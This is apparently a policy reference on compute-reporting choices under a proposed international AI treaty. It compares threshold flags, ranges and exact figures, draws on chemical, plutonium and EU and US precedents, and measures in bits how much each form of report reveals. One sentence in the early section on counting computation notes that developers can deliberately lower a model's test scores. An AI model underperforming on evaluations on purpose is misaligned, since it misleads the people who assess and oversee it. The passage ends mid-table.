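# Threshold flags, ranges or exact figures: what states should report under a compute agreement

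## What would a compute agreement ask states to report?

A compute agreement is a proposed kind of treaty under which states would limit, or at least disclose, the computing power ("compute") they use to train artificial intelligence. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have proposed several, and most of the proposals depend on states reporting on their chips and training projects. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include a registry of where AI chips are, and five include some reporting of how the owners use them.

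States would also have to choose how much detail to report. A state could declare only whether a training project exceeds an agreed threshold, place it in a coarse range, or give the exact figure. The choice matters because a rival may read the report and learn something about the state's capacity from the same figure that reassures it about compliance.

### Why count computation

Governments worry about what AI models can do, but capabilities are hard to measure, so a treaty might limit computation instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, concedes in its *Summary* (2026) of verification methods that evaluating the most advanced systems remains a hard problem. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement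 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would have preferred to limit capabilities, but settled on computation as the available proxy because nobody can confidently predict, before training, what a new system will be able to do.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that a developer can estimate computation in advance from only the model's architecture and the amount of training data, and that companies do this anyway because large runs are expensive (about $70 million for 10^26 operations, at the rental prices the paper assumes). A cloud provider can also check how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. As long as the training method stays the same, a developer can't cut computation without getting a weaker model, but can often lower a model's test score on purpose.

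Outsiders can also compare a state's report with what is known about who makes and owns chips. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and very few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but a state could still hide a good deal of compute among the other 4.5 million.

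None of this makes reported figures reliable by itself. Domestic rules already use compute thresholds, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of them has an independent technical way to verify that a reported amount is accurate.

Computation is also an imperfect proxy for capability. Heim and Koessler explain that computation correlates with a model's error on its training task, that error correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect. The relationship between computation and capability also changes over time, since better algorithms reach the same performance with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the computation required falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model trained at a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations two years after signature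 could match one that needed 9 × 10^26 operations at signature. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by using more computation to run it, a stage called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing compute thresholds and finds none that attaches an obligation to inference.

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute thresholds should serve as a first filter that triggers notification and closer scrutiny, and that they generally should not determine which safety measures a developer must take. Their reasoning supports a duty to report much better than it supports a ban. Scher and colleagues do propose a ban, because they think setting a limit too high would be catastrophic and no better measure is ready. Both positions leave open what states should put in their reports.

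### Units, lines and counting rules

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. A training run is the computation that produces or updates an AI model, and its size is measured in total FLOP. FLOP/s, or operations per second, is easily confused with FLOP but measures the speed of hardware. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which would perform a total of 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate.

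A cluster is a set of AI chips connected to work on the same task. One can describe its size in FLOP/s or in chips, but chips differ widely in speed, so proposals convert them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. (Scher and colleagues write 990 trillion into their draft; the round number is within about 1% of theirs.)

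Chips seldom work at their peak rate, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload uses, and it can change an estimate a lot. Scher and colleagues say that 10^22 FLOP would take 16 H100s around a week, which is true only if the chips run at their peak. At 40% utilisation, the same job takes 18 days.

An agreement can set limits and reporting lines on these scales. A limit is the most the agreement allows. A reporting line is the amount above which the agreement requires reporting or monitoring, and it may be at or below the limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP for new training runs and a reporting line of 10^22 FLOP.

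Before states can compare a training run with a threshold, they need a shared rule for which computation counts towards the total. Otherwise, two honest states could report different figures for the same work. Developers first train a model on a very large body of data (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that post-training usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of in 2024. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, so their rules also cover post-training, with a stricter limit for models that predate the agreement.

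### An example run

The examples throughout use the same invented case. A state has a site with 20,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. It trains one model there for 100 days at 40% utilisation. The agreed limit is 10^26 FLOP.

The size of the run is the number of chips times the peak rate of each, times utilisation, times the duration in seconds. A hundred days is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, so:

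20,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The run is legal, at 69% of the limit, but the same hardware could have broken the limit. It would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 145 days at the same utilisation, or within the original 100 days at 58% utilisation. Someone who knew the exact number of chips but not how the state used them could not tell whether the run complied.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres of about 10 megawatts (some 10,000 H100-equivalents) or more, and this site is twice that size. A rival would therefore probably know that the site exists, but would lack an account of the work done there.

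### Runs, clusters and national totals

A report on a training run describes an activity, and it shows directly whether the state stayed within a limit on training. The state can report a forecast before the run or a result afterwards. Scher and colleagues' draft requires a state to report each run above the reporting line before it starts, with an estimate of the total FLOP. In the example, the state would have to forecast both the duration and the utilisation, so the final total could differ from the forecast even if the state acted in good faith.

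A report on a cluster describes equipment, so it stays valid while the chips stay in place, and an inspector can check it against the equipment itself. However, according to an August 2026 article in the defence-policy magazine War on the Rocks, the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so its size shows what a state could do but not what it did. Cluster reports and run reports also do not match one to one, because a cluster can host many runs and a run can spread over several clusters. Scher and colleagues ask for both, with a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents that states would update at least every 90 days.

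A national total is the number of chips a state controls, or all the computation it used in a year. Limits on single runs don't depend on it, but it serves as a cross-check that can help reveal chips that appear in production or import records but not in any declared cluster. It is also the figure closest to what this reference calls posture, meaning what a state's reports show of its capacity, plans and readiness to expand. Outsiders already try to estimate national totals. In the Epoch AI count, 1.12 million of the chips not traced to a particular company were attributable to China.

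### Flags, bins and quantities

A state can report each of these objects in three forms. A flag, sometimes called a threshold attestation, is a yes-or-no statement that a run or cluster is above or below a threshold. A bin is a range that contains the amount. A quantity report gives the amount itself, exact or rounded. The table shows the example in all three forms, assuming the agreement also sets a reporting threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents for clusters.

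| Form | The run | The site |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Below 10^26 FLOP | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Bin | 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Quantity | 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 20,000 H100-equivalents |

Flags, ranges and exact figures differ in how finely they divide the compute scale. A flag uses one threshold to divide it into two bins, and a second threshold makes three. With enough thresholds, the bins become so narrow that the report is a rounded figure. A state that rounds its run to 7 × 10^25 FLOP has in effect reported a range from 6.5 to 7.5 × 10^25.

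The quantity determines both the bin and the flag, but the bin determines the flag only if the limit is one of the bin's edges. If the parties had set the limit at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and kept bins that run from one power of ten to the next, the example run would be illegal, but its bin would not show it. A negotiator who wants bins therefore has to set them together with the limits and change them when the limits change.

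Filing no report can also serve as a flag. If states must report only runs above a threshold, a state that files nothing is claiming that every run on its territory was below it. That claim includes runs the government may not know about, such as those at a private company.

### Who receives the report

A state's own government usually receives the figures first, collecting them from companies under domestic law. It can then report to a rival state, an inspectorate or the public, in a different form for each. In the example, the state might give an international inspectorate the figure of 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, tell its rival only that the figure is below the threshold, and publish nothing.

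That arrangement works only if the inspectorate keeps the figure to itself, and the proposals differ on this. The War on the Rocks article describes a possible US-Chinese agreement in which a jointly governed secretariat receives narrowly specified reports of chip use and compares them with chip inventories. The inspected party would be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors representing the United States and China must approve every run above the reporting line. The technical body also shares information about declared runs with both countries so that each can check the other independently, which means a state reporting to that body is in practice reporting to its rival.

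Publishing the figures reveals them to every rival state and competing company at once, and this cannot be undone. But it also lets independent researchers check the figures against satellite images and chip sales, which may matter to smaller states that have no seat in the inspectorate and little intelligence-gathering capacity of their own.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

A compute agreement would mean little without the United States and China. The two countries are talking about AI, but their public statements do not mention compute reporting. They held a first official round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not continue after the US administration changed. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still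 called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent described this as a communication channel rather than a treaty, and that the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks. Five days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Chinese State Council confirmed both, calling them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to the two statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026),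 the dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the next exchange is due by November.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to set up the alert channel and to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, as well as the Chinese news agency Xinhua's account of Xi's call to keep AI under human control. Chips remained a point of friction. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain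 advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

As of late November 2026, the two governments have announced no duty to declare a training run, register a cluster or disclose a national total. The incident channel would not create one, because it covers things that have gone wrong, and a very large training run can go to plan. The Asia Society analysis predicts that one to two years of work will yield a layered arrangement of technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, rather than a single arms-control treaty. A threshold flag or a range might fit among such measures sooner than a full register of chips would. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) judge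 in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available ways of checking AI commitments vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing.

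## What forms of reporting do existing treaties and AI rules use?

Negotiators of a compute agreement could borrow much of its reporting system from existing treaties and AI rules. States have declared chemicals and civil plutonium to international bodies since the late 1990s, and the European Union and several American authorities have written compute thresholds into rules for AI companies. These rules use threshold flags, ranges and quantities, sometimes on the same form. The chemical rules require more exact figures for more dangerous substances, and both the chemical and the European AI rules reserve the most exact figures for the body that supervises compliance.

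### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets industry make toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. Each state declares this production to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose Technical Secretariat sends inspectors to the plants. The detail required depends on which of three lists, called schedules, the chemical is on. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 consists mostly of chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts and that can be made into such agents. Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene that industry makes on a large scale.

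A facility that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must report how much it produced and consumed, and its inventory at the end of the year, according to a handbook for American companies on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Traders must report imports and exports of any amount. The Convention allows each state no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for permitted purposes, and inspectors could hardly check that limit if states declared only broad ranges.

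The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* requires states to report amounts only for sites above a threshold of 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical. A state must declare how much each of these sites produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the previous year, and forecast production, processing and consumption for the next. It must also give each plant's production capacity for the chemical. The output figures resemble a report on a training run, and the capacity figure resembles a report on a cluster.

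A state must declare a Schedule 2 plant that exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years, even if the plant has since stopped production. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) refers to "nil declarations" for Schedule 2 sites. A similar rule for compute would keep a cluster in the reporting system for some years after its last large run.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* requires states to report a site's approximate production as a range if the site has a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a listed chemical in a year. The lowest of the five ranges starts at 30 tonnes, the dividing lines between them are at 200, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tonnes, and the highest range has no upper limit.

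The same state must declare its national production of each Schedule 3 chemical as a quantity, along with its imports from and exports to each country. If a country has only one producer of a chemical, the Secretariat can read that producer's output from the national total, even though the site declaration gives only a range. A compute agreement would have the same problem in any country with only one or two large AI developers.

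The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers plants that make no scheduled chemicals but might be able to. Under its *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, states list every site that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of "discrete organic chemicals", a category that includes most carbon compounds, and report each site's production in one of three ranges: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or above 10,000 tonnes. For chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the threshold drops to 30 tonnes of a single chemical at one plant, and states use four ranges, splitting the lowest one at 200 tonnes.

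The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, explains many of these choices. Plants that handle phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine have to give more specific figures because chemical weapons agents contain these elements, so the plants pose a greater risk. The declaration threshold for these plants is 30 tonnes, but inspections begin only above 200 tonnes, so states learn about plants that nobody routinely inspects. The analysis calls the low threshold a confidence-building measure.

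According to the same analysis, some negotiating countries wanted routine verification of every plant capable of making weapons chemicals, to deter secret production. Others wanted to leave out plants that made no scheduled chemicals, because they feared harm to their industries and expected trouble identifying all the plants. The two groups agreed to declare the most significant sites immediately and start inspections in the fourth year. Many countries also worried that an incomplete list would put them in violation, so the Convention lets them ask the Secretariat for help compiling it.

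Schedule 3 inspections are lighter than Schedule 2 inspections. They are limited to 24 hours instead of 96, and inspectors can see records only by agreement. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site attributes the lighter treatment to the lower risk and a wish to burden industry no more than necessary. The same considerations probably explain why Schedule 3 sites report ranges. Requiring an exact figure from a site would achieve little if inspectors had no right to see the records behind it.

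The chemical system also uses a flag. A declaration form published by Oman's Environment Authority has a yes-or-no question on whether a site made more than 200 tonnes of any individual chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. On the same form, the state counts the plants in each production range. The answer to the question can't be worked out from the ranges, because they cover a plant's combined output of all such chemicals. A plant that made 150 tonnes each of two such chemicals would be in the 200 to 1,000 tonne range, but the answer would be "no". A compute form could need both a range and a flag for the same reason, for example if the range covered all the training at a site and the flag covered the largest single run.

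Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, other states see less than the Secretariat does. On request, the Secretariat gives them a list of declared Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites, with the owner, the address and the names of the chemicals. The list omits current production amounts, so a rival does not learn from it even the production range of a Schedule 3 site. But if a site has made a scheduled chemical for weapons at any time since 1946, other states can obtain the quantity and the dates.

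### Plutonium

Nine countries agreed in 1997 to publish how much civil plutonium they hold. The important category is separated plutonium, which reprocessing plants extract from used reactor fuel and a state could use in weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1998), usually cited as INFCIRC/549, lists the nine as Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Five of them have nuclear weapons, but the figures cover only civil material.

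According to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, the nine agreed to publish occasional statements of their nuclear strategy, annual figures for their plutonium holdings, and annual estimates of the plutonium in their spent fuel. The guidelines also encourage them to balance supply and demand so that they accumulate as little separated plutonium as practical. The guidelines set no maximum, so there is no limit that a flag could report as crossed. Other countries need quantities to see whether stocks are growing or shrinking.

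The published quantities are rounded. In the IAEA's *Annual Figures for Holdings of Civil Unirradiated Plutonium*, the United States rounded its totals to 1,000 kg for 1997 and to 100 kg for the end of 1998. Both forms treat amounts under 500 kg separately, since rounding to the nearest 1,000 kg would turn them into zero.

Rounding to 100 kg hides little about a large stock. Russia declared 66.1 tonnes for 2024, up from 64.9 tonnes the year before, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The rounding step is 0.15% of Russia's stock, which is equivalent to 30 of the 20,000 H100-equivalents at the example site in the previous section. Rounding this finely would therefore conceal almost nothing about a cluster.

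It could still conceal enough plutonium for a bomb. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the approximate amount from which a state could make one, and 100 kg is more than twelve times that. The published totals can show a trend over the years, but inspectors need the records of individual facilities to confirm that no one has removed enough for a weapon.

The plutonium declarations also distinguish between where material is held and who owns it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reports that the United Kingdom held 140.9 tonnes of separated plutonium, of which 24.1 tonnes belonged to other countries, mainly Japan. States that declare chips would have to make the same distinction, because companies own and rent data centres abroad. Otherwise, two states might both count the same cluster, or each might leave it for the other to report.

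Some of the countries also volunteer figures for highly enriched uranium, another material usable in weapons, and choose how precise to be. France gave its holdings to the nearest kilogram (5,363 kg), and Germany to the nearest 10 kg. These differences matter little in a voluntary publication, but they would matter more if inspectors had to add up the figures and compare the total with a limit.

### The European Union

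The EU AI Act of 2024 begins with a flag. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if the developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion, or of learning that the model will meet it. (How the EU counts the FLOP is a matter for a later section.)

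According to the Act's preamble, the deadline can be this early because large training runs take considerable planning and developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can tell before a run ends whether it will cross the threshold. An early flag does, however, depend on a forecast.

The developer's notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the criterion. The developer may also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission must publish a list of the models that do pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The public therefore receives a flag for each model, but can't tell from the flag alone how much training compute the model used or whether compute was the reason for listing it, because the Commission can also list models for other reasons.

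The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models, including those below 10^25 FLOP, to document the computational resources used for training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Developers need not file this documentation routinely, but the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, can request it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 FLOP as an indicative threshold for general-purpose models.

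The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, provides a Model Documentation Form for these records. The form has two versions of some fields, with more precise entries for the AI Office than for the national authorities that supervise AI in each member country. Its fields for training are:

| Field | For the AI Office | For national authorities |
|---|---|---|
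| Computation | At least two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Order of magnitude, such as 10^24 FLOP |
| Training time | Days elapsed and total days of chip use | Under 1 month, 1 to 3 months, 3 to 6 months, or over 6 months |

The form also has a field for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and two fields for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), one for a figure and one for a range. Companies that build products on the model receive some of the documentation, but the Act does not entitle them to the training compute figure.

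If a company covered by the Act had trained the example model of 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, it would give the AI Office that figure. The order of magnitude it would give a national authority could be read as 10^25, because the exponent is 25, or as 10^26, the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale. A treaty that used orders of magnitude would have to specify which convention applies, or two honest states could report the same run differently.

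The Act also explains, at least partly, why the fields differ. Article 78 requires authorities to request only data they strictly need for their work, and to protect trade secrets. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and has to judge whether one has crossed 10^25 FLOP, while national authorities mostly supervise particular uses of AI, for which a rough size is usually enough.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Signing the Code is optional. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter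 on safety and security, which does not include the documentation form. Both companies must still keep the records the Act requires.

### The United States

The first American reporting system came closer than the European one to what a compute treaty might need, because it covered clusters as well as models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. Under the order, the Commerce Department had to require reports from companies that were training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

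Companies above the order's threshold for models had to describe their training activities, how they protected the finished model and the results of safety tests. The order did not list total FLOP among the items to report, but it did require an amount for clusters. Any company that acquired, developed or possessed a cluster with a peak rate above 10^20 operations per second had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total available computing power.

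In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. Companies would have notified the department if they were carrying out such a run or acquiring such a cluster, or planned to do so within six months. The department would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days, combining an early flag with detailed follow-up. For seven quarters after a notification, a company with no such activity would have had to confirm that it had none, whereas many reporting systems take silence to mean no activity.

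President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never made the rule final. The rule would not have covered the example site or run anyway. The site's peak rate of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s is a fifth of the cluster threshold, and the run is below the 10^26 FLOP threshold, though well above the EU threshold.

State laws have since adopted the 10^26 figure, but use it to decide which companies they cover. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Companies that train such models must publish basic information about each new one, such as release date, languages and intended uses, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries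 of their risk assessments. Companies don't have to disclose in any of these documents how much computation they used.

An outsider can still infer a threshold flag. When a company publishes a report that SB 53 requires for a frontier model, it in effect confirms that it trained the model with more than 10^26 operations. A missing report doesn't show that a company's models are smaller, since the company may be breaking the law.

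New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also combines a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue test of $500 million. Covered companies must publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours, but the compute threshold again only determines which companies the law covers.

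American lawmakers have kept the compute threshold but dropped the duty to report an amount of compute. This suits a state government that wants to know how a few large companies manage risk. It would be less useful to a rival country, which would have no figure to compare with satellite images or chip sales.

### Proposals for a treaty

The treaty proposals start reporting at much lower levels, and some require far more information. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP and would require reports on training runs from 10^22 FLOP and on clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The American order started at 10^26 FLOP for training runs and about 100,000 H100-equivalents for clusters. Scher and colleagues chose a numerical limit partly to avoid disputes over how to interpret qualitative language, and they point to the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground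 nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

The FLOP estimate is a small part of the advance report in the draft treaty. A state must also give the treaty's technical body access to all the training code and data. Inspectors may review the material on site under supervision but may not remove data or storage devices. If the state refuses sufficient access, the technical body can deny permission for the training run.

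The draft's commentary describes runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP as requiring "reporting but not approval", but the article itself prohibits a run from starting until American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it in writing. If the article prevails, the report is in effect an application for a permit, so it must contain enough information for the inspectors to judge the run, which a flag would not provide.

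For clusters, Scher and colleagues would require a register of the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would submit it within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. After that, they would have to give 14 days' notice and obtain approval before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until the technical body certified its destruction. The register is more detailed than a quantity report, so an inspector could look for a particular chip as well as count the total.

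The reporting threshold is 10^22 FLOP because a run of that size needs more hardware than a hobbyist would use by accident. Few individuals own sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, but a much higher hardware threshold would make it easier to spread a forbidden run over several unregistered clusters. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is deliberately low. In the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues compare it with the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model.

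They also allow exceptions. The technical body could permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, unless the United States or China vetoed the exception. A reported run above 10^24 FLOP would therefore not always be a violation, and a flag alone could cause alarm over an authorised run.

Other proposals have higher thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four specify thresholds, while the other four concentrate on verification and leave the numbers open. The four that specify thresholds are the MIRI draft, the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues.

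Aguirre proposes a training limit of 10^27 FLOP and a licence from 10^25 FLOP, as do Miotti and colleagues. For processing speed, Miotti and colleagues would require licences from 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100-equivalents) and ban anything above 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100-equivalents). Aguirre sets both thresholds ten times higher. Al Ramiah and colleagues give only a training limit, of 10^25 FLOP.

These differences would change what the example state had to report. Its run of 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP would need a licence under Aguirre's and Miotti's proposals and would be illegal under the other two. Its site of 20,000 H100-equivalents would need a licence under Aguirre's thresholds but would exceed Miotti's limit on processing speed.

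Koopmanschap and Barten also record that the proposals by Aguirre, Miotti and Scher include reports on how owners use their chips, while the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues does not. That proposal relies on tracking chip production, checking the customers of compute providers, and building licences into the chips' firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware). If the firmware controls worked, the chips would enforce the limit, and a rival might need less information about individual runs. It would still need assurance that every known chip had the controls and that no other chips existed.

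A state that accepted the MIRI draft would disclose much more than it would under any AI rule now in force, and for a different purpose. The European and American rules help a government supervise companies that it can penalize. A compute treaty would have to reassure another state, which has no such power, and Scher and colleagues cite arms control as a precedent for this. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the exact locations of all their declared strategic arms in a classified agreement that kept them from the public.

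The table lists the rules and proposals as of late November 2026. Its thresholds in operations per second apply to hardware.

| Rule or proposal | Line | Form | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 1 | Any amount for trade; declared facilities for production | Quantity | OPCW | In force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne | Quantity | OPCW | In force |
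| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | Five ranges for sites; quantities for national totals | OPCW | In force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 for some chemicals | Three or four ranges, with a flag at 200 tonnes for some chemicals | OPCW | In force |
| Plutonium guidelines | None | Quantity, rounded to 100 kg | IAEA members and the public | Voluntary, in use |
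| EU AI Act, notification | 10^25 FLOP | Flag with supporting information | European Commission | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Model Documentation Form | General-purpose models, indicatively from 10^23 FLOP | Quantity or order of magnitude | AI Office or national authorities, on request | Voluntary form for records that the Act requires |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^20 operations per second | Description of training; quantity for clusters | US Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
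| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | No compute figure | State and public receive safety information | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | No compute figure | State and public receive safety information | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Scher and colleagues | Report from 10^22 FLOP, limit 10^24; register above 16 H100-equivalents | Estimated quantity for runs; chip register for clusters | Technical body, which informs the US and China about runs | Proposal |
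| Miotti and colleagues | Licence from 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s; limits 10^27 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s | Licence application and usage reports | Licensing authority | Proposal |
| Aguirre | Licence from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s; limits 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s | Licence application and usage reports | Licensing authority | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Limit 10^25 FLOP | No usage reports | None for usage | Proposal |

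## How much does each form of report reveal?

How much a report reveals depends on what the rival already believed. If the rival already knew that a state's largest run was below 10^26 FLOP, a flag confirming this would reveal nothing, but the rival might still learn something from the exact figure. Information theory can measure the change in the rival's knowledge. On the assumptions used below, a flag reveals about a tenth as much information as a figure with two significant digits. This measure doesn't account for how much the state minds the rival knowing, and the results change considerably as reports accumulate.

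### Counting in bits

Information is measured in bits. One bit is what someone learns from a yes-or-no answer when both answers seemed equally likely. Picking out one of four equally likely possibilities takes two such answers, so it gives 2 bits. More generally, someone who learns a fact to which they had given probability p gains log2(1/p) bits, so they gain more from less expected facts. Entropy is the average gain over all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

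*Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) uses entropy to measure how much a program reveals about a secret. It defines leakage as how much observing the program reduces an attacker's uncertainty. The observations sort the possible secrets into groups, and the leakage is the entropy of that grouping. The same measure works for a compute report, since flags and ranges also sort the possible amounts of compute into groups.

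Suppose a rival thinks a run equally likely to lie in any of the four decades from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, where a decade is a factor of ten. Within each decade, the rival considers every equal step on a logarithmic scale equally likely. A flag at 10^26 will then come back "above" with probability 1/4 and "below" with probability 3/4, so its entropy is:

1/4 × log2(4) + 3/4 × log2(4/3) ≈ 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81 bits

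Four bins, each one decade wide, are equally likely, so a bin gives log2(4) = 2 bits.

A figure with two significant digits gives 8.2 bits. It can take 90 values in each decade, from 1.0 to 9.9, or 360 across the four decades. These values are not equally likely because they are unevenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The value 1.1 covers about 4% of a decade, while 9.8 covers only 0.4%. Weighting each value by its probability gives 6.2 bits for the digits, and the decade adds 2. If all 360 values were equally likely, the total would be log2(360) ≈ 8.5 bits.

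These are averages, and a particular report can reveal more or less. The example run of 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP would be flagged "below", which reveals only 0.4 bits because the rival already expected it. Reporting the run's bin would reveal 2 bits, and reporting its two-digit figure would reveal 9.3 bits. If the run had crossed the threshold, the flag would have revealed 2 bits, as much as the bin.

The results also depend on where the line is and how common large runs are. A flag at 10^25 would halve the rival's range and give one bit, the most a single flag can give on average. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that developers would have released between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. By then, a rival might be 95% sure that a leading state had crossed that line. A flag of "above" would give the rival less than 0.1 bits, while "below" would give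 more than 4.

### Choosing the width of a bin

Narrower bins reveal more. If the bins are equally wide on a logarithmic scale, halving their width doubles their number and adds exactly one bit of information. Each further digit in a rounded figure adds about 3.3 bits, or log2(10). The table uses the same four decades as before.

| Report | Highest amount in a bin relative to the lowest | Average bits |
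|---|---|---|
| Two bins | 100 times | 1 |
| Four bins | 10 times | 2 |
| Eight bins | 3.2 times | 3 |
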